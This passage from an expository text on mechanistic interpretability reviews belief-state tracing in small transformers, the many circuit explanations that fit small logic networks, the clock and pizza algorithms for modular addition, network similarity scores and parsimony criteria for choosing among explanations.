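Belief states form a continuum, but a table with a few rows would be easier to use. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, X tested when such a table fairly describes a transformer. His process had four hidden states and six symbols. He kept the transition probabilities the same and varied how much the symbols reveal about the state. With easy observability, three of the four states each produce one symbol at least 72% of the time. With hard observability, no state produces any symbol more than 25% of the time. He trained five two-layer transformers at each of three observability levels, and all 15 predicted almost as well as an ideal observer.

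X then sorted each network's activations into four clusters and matched the clusters to the hidden states. On new sequences, he counted how often the network went from one cluster to another and compared these frequencies with the true transition probabilities. The error below is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. X repeated the procedure on untrained networks with the same architecture, and also assigned states at random.

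| Observability | Trained | Untrained | Random states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 |

Training made almost no difference with easy observability (the first row), though without the untrained networks for comparison, that row would look like the best evidence that training had produced four states. A likely explanation is that even an untrained transformer passes the latest symbol along in its activations, and in this case that symbol is almost enough to identify the state. Training clearly helped only with medium observability, where the trained network did better than the untrained one for all five random seeds. With hard observability, the recovered transitions were no better than random ones.

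The belief probe had the same problem at every level. It explained 93%, 85% and 78% of the variance in the ideal observer's beliefs, but did about equally well on untrained networks. A probe that used only the last four symbols, with no network, did as well or better. The constrained beliefs suggest why: if a belief is roughly a sum of contributions from recent symbols, a linear probe can calculate it from any activations that preserve those symbols. The random networks of Riechers and colleagues did badly on a similar test, but on different processes, so both results can be correct. Each new process therefore needs an untrained control.

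#### Swapping and forcing states

X also ran two tests that altered the activations. The first was the swap test from the first section, with donor activations from either the same cluster or a different one. In the second, the forcing test, he replaced the activations with a cluster's average and compared the network's prediction with the symbol probabilities of the matching hidden state. As a control, he also used the average of a wrong cluster. All the figures are divergences.

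| Observability | Swap, same cluster | Swap, different cluster | Not forced | Right cluster | Wrong cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.009 | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.007 | 0.080 | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

With easy and medium observability, it matters which cluster the activations come from. With hard observability, forcing the wrong state improved the match almost as much as forcing the right one, so the four clusters explain very little there.

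Despite that failure, the networks had learned something about the process, since they still predicted almost perfectly. Even an ideal observer could identify the current hidden state only 38% of the time with hard observability and 56% with easy observability. When the evidence is so weak, the observer's beliefs change gradually and don't fall into four groups. A continuous state description could still be correct.

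X's tests show that the clusters group together moments with similar predictions, but they can't show that one state produces the next. He took the activations after the second and final layer, where they affect only the prediction at their own position. The table's arrows therefore needn't represent causes, as with the shuffled objects.

### Interventions before the last layer

To find out how a network uses a belief, a researcher has to change the belief before the network finishes its computation. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes such a test on networks that had to infer a hidden cause from its effects. The experimenters added fixed amounts along the direction that represented the belief, just after the attention step that the networks relied on. The networks' estimate of the cause and their prediction of another of its effects both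 changed as Bayes's rule requires. This is better evidence than a change in one output, because a direction that merely favoured one answer would be unlikely to have the right effect on both.

Dai and colleagues intervened at every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a pretrained language model, while it predicted hidden Markov sequences in its prompt. For processes in which an observer has to combine a lot of evidence, a probe could read the observer's belief in the first three layers. But replacing the activations at the current position in those layers, even all of them, did not change the prediction as it should have, while replacing them in later layers did. The early replacements may have failed because later layers can still gather evidence from earlier positions, which the experimenters left unchanged. In OLMo-2-1B, a model that was worse at the task, a probe also read the beliefs well, but no replacement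 in any layer produced the right predictions.

Ordinary text has no known hidden process to compare with. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for belief-like triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts in Gemma-2-9B. Five of 13 promising groups of features passed a test of whether position within the shape helps to predict the text. Steering the model also supported the interpretation for only one of those five.

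## Same behaviour, different circuits: small logic networks and modular addition

If researchers know which process generated a transformer's training data and what an attention head can compute, they can work out much of what the heads must do. More often they know only how a network behaves and want to find the parts responsible. To find out how many functional explanations fit a network's behaviour, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation, since nobody can list them all for a large network.

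### Every explanation of a small network

The main example is a network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. A table with four rows completely describes its behaviour.

An explanation of how a small logic network produces its behaviour must specify which neurons and connections matter and which logic gate each neuron computes. Méloux and colleagues divide existing research into two strategies.

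- *Where-then-what* starts with the circuit. They ran every possible circuit as a network of its own, with everything else removed, and kept those that made no errors. Then they listed the logic gates that would fit the activations of each neuron in these circuits.
- *What-then-where* starts with an algorithm. They chose a formula for XOR, looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate results, and tested each match with interchange interventions, which copy a variable's value from one run into another.

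The first strategy produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in all. For the second, they tried only two of the 56 XOR formulas they considered possible for a network of this depth. Both passed every test, with 159 perfect matches in total.

A smaller network, made up for illustration, shows how one circuit can have two interpretations:

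h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = max(0, 2(x₁ + x₂) − 1), y = 3h₁ − 2h₂

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

One analyst counts any h₁ above 0 as "true", so that h₁ computes OR, and counts only h₂ = 3 as "true", so that h₂ computes AND. The output is then "h₁ and not h₂". Another analyst chooses different cutoffs, so that h₁ computes AND, h₂ computes OR, and the output is "h₂ and not h₁". Both explanations are correct in every row, although they swap the functions of the two neurons.

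An interchange intervention can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 0, 0 but copies in h₁ = 1 from a run on 0, 1. The first analyst expects an output of 1, because OR has become true and AND is still false. The second expects 0, because h₁ = 1 doesn't count as true for AND. The network gives y = 3, which is above any sensible threshold for a 1, so the first analyst is right. The first explanation's predictions also hold for every other swap between these runs.

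Interventions therefore rule out some explanations that ordinary inputs can't, but Méloux and colleagues were still left with many. One likely reason is that a value passing through several neurons in succession can be swapped at any of them. They count two explanations as incompatible if they give different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different neurons. The second condition is strict, since two neurons along one path might both belong in a longer explanation, while different algorithms are harder to reconcile.

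#### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search with other logic gates, other random starting weights, and two to five neurons per hidden layer. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. These medians leave out networks for which they found no explanation. The true numbers for the first strategy are higher, because the researchers examined only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match with an algorithm.

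Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four gates. The researchers had expected a reduction because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity for each one.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers were small enough to search and contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can be combined with any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit of this kind or at least 3,209.

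### Does it matter?

Méloux and colleagues suggest several responses. One is to accept many explanations if each is good enough for prediction or control. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations give identical predictions from different basic quantities. Another is to set a stricter standard, such as requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out. A third is to require an explanation to pass many different kinds of test. They doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would be enough, because it would mean rejecting a quite different explanation just because its circuit has one more neuron.

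*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) develops this into a general argument. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Using the standard statistics of the time, they found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotions. The paper distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit the same behaviour. In *underspecification*, the evidence is too weak to choose between them, and restricting which explanations are allowed helps. In *overdetermination*, the system has several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour alone, and making more interventions helps.

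The relay circuit with two parallel wires is a simple case of overdetermination, because each wire alone is a minimal circuit that reproduces the behaviour. The two circuits are mirror images, so a preference for simplicity can't choose between them. Finding both requires cutting the wires together as well as separately, because cutting only one changes nothing and might suggest that it has no function. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that the evidence allows and saying which questions an explanation is meant to answer. If some questions are left out, the number of explanations that fit perfectly stays the same or grows.

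#### Different circuits in language models

Different circuits may also implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task, in which a model that has read A B C D and later reads A B C should continue with D. The researchers sorted the vocabulary into four bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control. They then ran an automatic circuit search three times per condition in each of five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

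Connections found with one band generally worked for the others too, even though the circuits for rare words were larger and had different connections, which might suggest that the models copied rare and common words by separate mechanisms. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within the same band also found different connections that did the same job. As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed that each rule relied on different components, and found that the same tests detected two mechanisms.

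They also criticise a common way of evaluating circuits, which keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component instead of just the selected connections. The extra connections raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points, so a circuit could pass largely because of connections it did not include.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, compared circuits found under different but defensible choices of analysis and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. The two results don't contradict each other, because the first study varied the inputs and this one varied the analysis. But a researcher who finds two circuits for one task can't assume either that they are equivalent or that they aren't. Alternative circuits may also be more common for some inputs than for others. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that,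 in language models from three families, alternative groups of neurons were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

### The clock and the pizza

Addition modulo p is a better-studied case of one behaviour with several possible mechanisms. Most experiments use a prime p, such as 59. For p = 59, every network that always answers correctly produces the same table of 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways networks compute it.

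Both start by placing the numbers around a circle. A clock face, with p = 12, is enough to show the difference. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. On a circle of radius 1, these are the points (cos 300°, sin 300°) = (0.5, −0.866) and (0, 1).

The *clock* method, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the angles. It uses the formulas

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
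sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β,

which give 0.866 and 0.5. That is the point at 30°, or 1 o'clock, and 10 + 3 is indeed 1 modulo 12. The method requires the network to multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other.

The *pizza* method instead takes the midpoint of the two points, (0.25, 0.067), which lies at an angle of 15° from the centre, half the angle of the answer. The numbers 6 and 7 also add up to 1, and their midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre, at 195°. Doubling either angle gives 30° after subtracting any full turn. So all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network has to identify that line, much like choosing a pair of opposite pizza slices.

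It can do this without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. For the midpoint (x, y), one version calculates

|x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2.

These come to 0.183 and 0.095, a point at about 27°, which is close enough to 30° to give the right hour. Networks can easily build absolute values from max(0, x), the function their neurons use.

#### Telling them apart

The pizza method has a weakness. The numbers 3 and 9 are on opposite sides of the clock, so their midpoint is the centre. So is the midpoint of 4 and 10, although the first pair adds up to 0 and the second to 2. With a prime p, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. If w is the angle between successive numbers, the two methods give a possible answer c these scores:

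clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of a circle. Networks compensate by using several circles that order the numbers differently, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to compare two one-layer transformers. One had constant attention, which gave every position equal weight and so couldn't multiply the inputs. The other had ordinary attention.

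- *Gradient symmetricity* is how similarly the score responds to small changes in the representations of a and b. The pizza method averages the two before doing anything else, so the responses should be identical. In the clock method, the effect of changing one depends on the other.
- *Distance irrelevance* compares how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b with how much it varies overall. A low value means that the difference accounts for most of the variation, as the extra factor predicts.

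| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention (pizza) | 99.37% | 0.17 |
| Ordinary attention (clock) | 33.36% | 0.85 |

When the constant-attention network was restricted to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. The network also made the predicted errors: with one circle, it got only 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at certain differences between a and b. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while the ordinary network got 100%.

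Like the response times of Cummins's multipliers, these scores distinguish the two methods only if they count as output.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks whose attention ranged from constant to ordinary. The method changed abruptly from pizza to clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to use the clock method. Some networks may use both methods at once, on different circles. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, so clock and pizza are unlikely to be the only methods.

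### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that clock and pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which also explains why a counter modulo 6 splits into counters modulo 2 and 3. To add modulo 91, one can add modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the answer must be 10, because no other number below 91 has both.

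No such split exists for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues proposed that networks use an approximate version instead. One of the circles in Zhong and colleagues' pizza network places successive numbers 17/59 of a turn apart. Seven such steps come to 119/59 of a turn, which is two full turns and 1/59 more, so 0 and 7 are neighbours. The numbers within three places of 0 on this circle are 7, 14, 21, 38, 45 and 52. Another circle in the same network has steps of 3/59 of a turn, and the numbers within three places of 0 are 1, 19, 20, 39, 40 and 58. If a neuron for each circle indicates that the answer is within three places of 0 on that circle, the answer must be 0, because no other number is that close on both.

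Real neurons respond to wider groups, and more strongly near the middle, so the network has to add up their contributions. With m circles that have *frequencies* f₁ to fₘ (17 and 3 in the example), McCracken and colleagues model the score for an answer c as

Σ cos(2πf(c − a − b)/p).

For the right answer every cosine is 1, so the score is m. For a wrong answer some cosines are lower, and with enough circles they pull the total well below m. If the frequencies are chosen at random, a number of them proportional to log p is provably enough to separate the right answer from the wrong ones by a reasonable margin.

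The experiments support much of this. In several types of network, the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus. When McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with the sine waves their model predicts, many networks remained perfectly accurate. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, networks favoured frequencies that divide the numbers into exact groups.

But this algorithm is a template that specifies which groups the neurons pick out and leaves open how the network combines a and b to pick them out. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search procedure that one programmer writes with a queue and another with a linked list. Anyone who thinks the choice between multiplying and averaging is part of the algorithm can accept their evidence and still conclude that there are two algorithms.

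#### A disc and a torus

In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, many of the same researchers went further and argued that the clock method as originally described doesn't occur in practice (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They found that the inputs to the neurons just after attention filled a disc, as they do when a network averages two points. A clock network should already have added the angles by this stage, so its activity should form a circle. Even the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published produced a disc. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with constant attention and those with ordinary attention were almost indistinguishable in this respect.

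An architecture that receives the two numbers side by side instead of combined developed a different shape, a torus, which is the surface of a ring doughnut. Its neurons carried all four quantities cos α, sin α, cos β and sin β, which together form the torus. Adding the two cosines together and the two sines together turns the torus into the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore regard the disc as a simplified torus and all these networks as members of one family.

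This is strong evidence against the idea that attention adds the angles. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain, because they concern how the whole network's scores depend on a and b. Two networks could start with the same disc and then process it differently. The name "clock" may describe the final scores better than it describes the steps that lead to them.

How many realisations the table has therefore depends on how much detail has to match.

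| What has to match | Realisations of addition modulo 59 |
|---|---|
| The 3,481 sums | 1 |
| Narrowing down the answer with several frequencies | 1, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| The shape of activity entering the first neurons | 2, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| The formula for the scores | At least 2, according to Zhong and colleagues |
| Which three of the 29 possible frequencies the network uses | 3,654 |
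| Every weight | Practically unlimited |

The two algorithms for tracking shuffled objects would likewise count as one if the description said only that a network combines shuffles in groups. Miłkowski made the same point about the two IBM computers. No single row is right for every purpose. McCracken and colleagues' template is enough to predict that a larger modulus will require more frequencies, but not which sums a network will get wrong when an experimenter removes all but one circle, since the pizza network failed at particular differences and the clock network didn't.

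### Comparing networks without explaining them

Both sides of this debate had to propose an algorithm before they could compare networks. Sun and Toneva's similarity score doesn't require one. An experimenter makes variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its answers, assuming that these changes leave its interpretation intact. The experimenter then checks whether a network's activations are more like those of its own variant or those of the other network.

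If the two networks share an interpretation, each should win about half the time. If they don't, a network's own variant should always win. With two comparisons in each of n rounds, and s wins for a network's own variant, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

It is 1 if s = n and 0 if s = 2n. The average of 0.43 among the four sorting procedures corresponds to a network's own variant winning about 79% of the time, and the average of 0.01 between sorting and counting corresponds to 99.5%. By this test, then, the sorting procedures are different but related, as their designers intended.

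The Pythia models, which ranged from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, closely resembled one another on the sentences about John and Mary. Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could therefore explain how the smallest model completes these sentences and apply the explanation to the largest. This would save a lot of work if it held for other tasks. The Pythia and GPT-2 families differed from each other, but two of the smaller Pythia models were more similar to GPT-2 models than expected, for unexplained reasons.

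They also compared two tasks within GPT-2: predicting the next word and naming parts of speech. The score was 0.48 for words and punctuation in general. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, but not for articles or prepositions. This fits the idea that grammar does more to determine where a sentence ends than which preposition comes next.

The test doesn't reveal what the shared interpretation is. Sun and Toneva also had to know which components of the language models didn't matter before they could make variants. For the sentences about John and Mary, they used circuits that other researchers had found, but they had to find the circuit for naming parts of speech themselves. Their mathematical analysis shows that the test can fail if variants of one interpretation differ greatly from each other, or if networks with different interpretations have similar activations.

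The approach also requires choosing a level of detail. If experimenters could change anything in a network that left its answers unchanged, a network that sorts would be a variant of one that counts, and every accurate network would have the same interpretation. Sun and Toneva accept this requirement and define equivalence only relative to the chosen level.

### Preferring the shortest explanation

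If several explanations pass every test, a researcher might still have a reason to prefer one. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the most concise explanation that is both *compositional* and *faithful*. An explanation is compositional if the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts and their connections. It is faithful if someone who had only the explanation could reconstruct what each explained component does, within a chosen margin of error.

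They measure the length of an explanation in bits:

length = wiring + components + interpretation.

The last term measures how much it takes to relate the components to ideas the reader already has. Breaking a component into simpler ones usually adds wiring but shortens the descriptions of the parts. Under Gauderis and colleagues' *parsimony criterion*, the new version is acceptable if the combined size of the wiring and descriptions falls by at least as much as any increase in the last term.

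As a rough example, the table for addition modulo 6 has 36 entries of log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits each, or 93 bits in total. Separate tables for addition modulo 2 and modulo 3 need 4 entries of 1 bit and 9 entries of 1.58 bits, or 18 bits in total. The split is therefore worthwhile if the wiring, converting numbers to and from remainders, and any extra difficulty for the reader add less than 75 bits altogether. Addition modulo 5 cannot be split this way.

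The proposal is useful because it turns a vague preference for simplicity into something researchers can calculate and dispute. But the term for difficulty of interpretation depends on the reader. A formula with cosines is easier to interpret for someone who knows trigonometry. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge this and mostly recommend minimising the other two terms, hoping that what is easy to compress is also easy to understand.

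The result also depends on which components an explanation has to reconstruct. If an analyst treats the whole network as a single component, the clock and pizza networks have the same shortest faithful explanation, "add the numbers and take the remainder". If the analyst requires a match at each layer, the explanations can differ again.

Requiring completeness may rule out more explanations than preferring brevity. For the two parallel wires, the explanations that mention only one wire are equally short, so preferring the shortest explanation doesn't settle which to use. But Gauderis and colleagues aim for an explanation that covers every component, which for that circuit means mentioning both wires. Many of the 85 circuits for XOR passed their test because Méloux and colleagues had removed the rest of the network before running them. Far fewer explanations would pass if they also had to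 account for the removed neurons.
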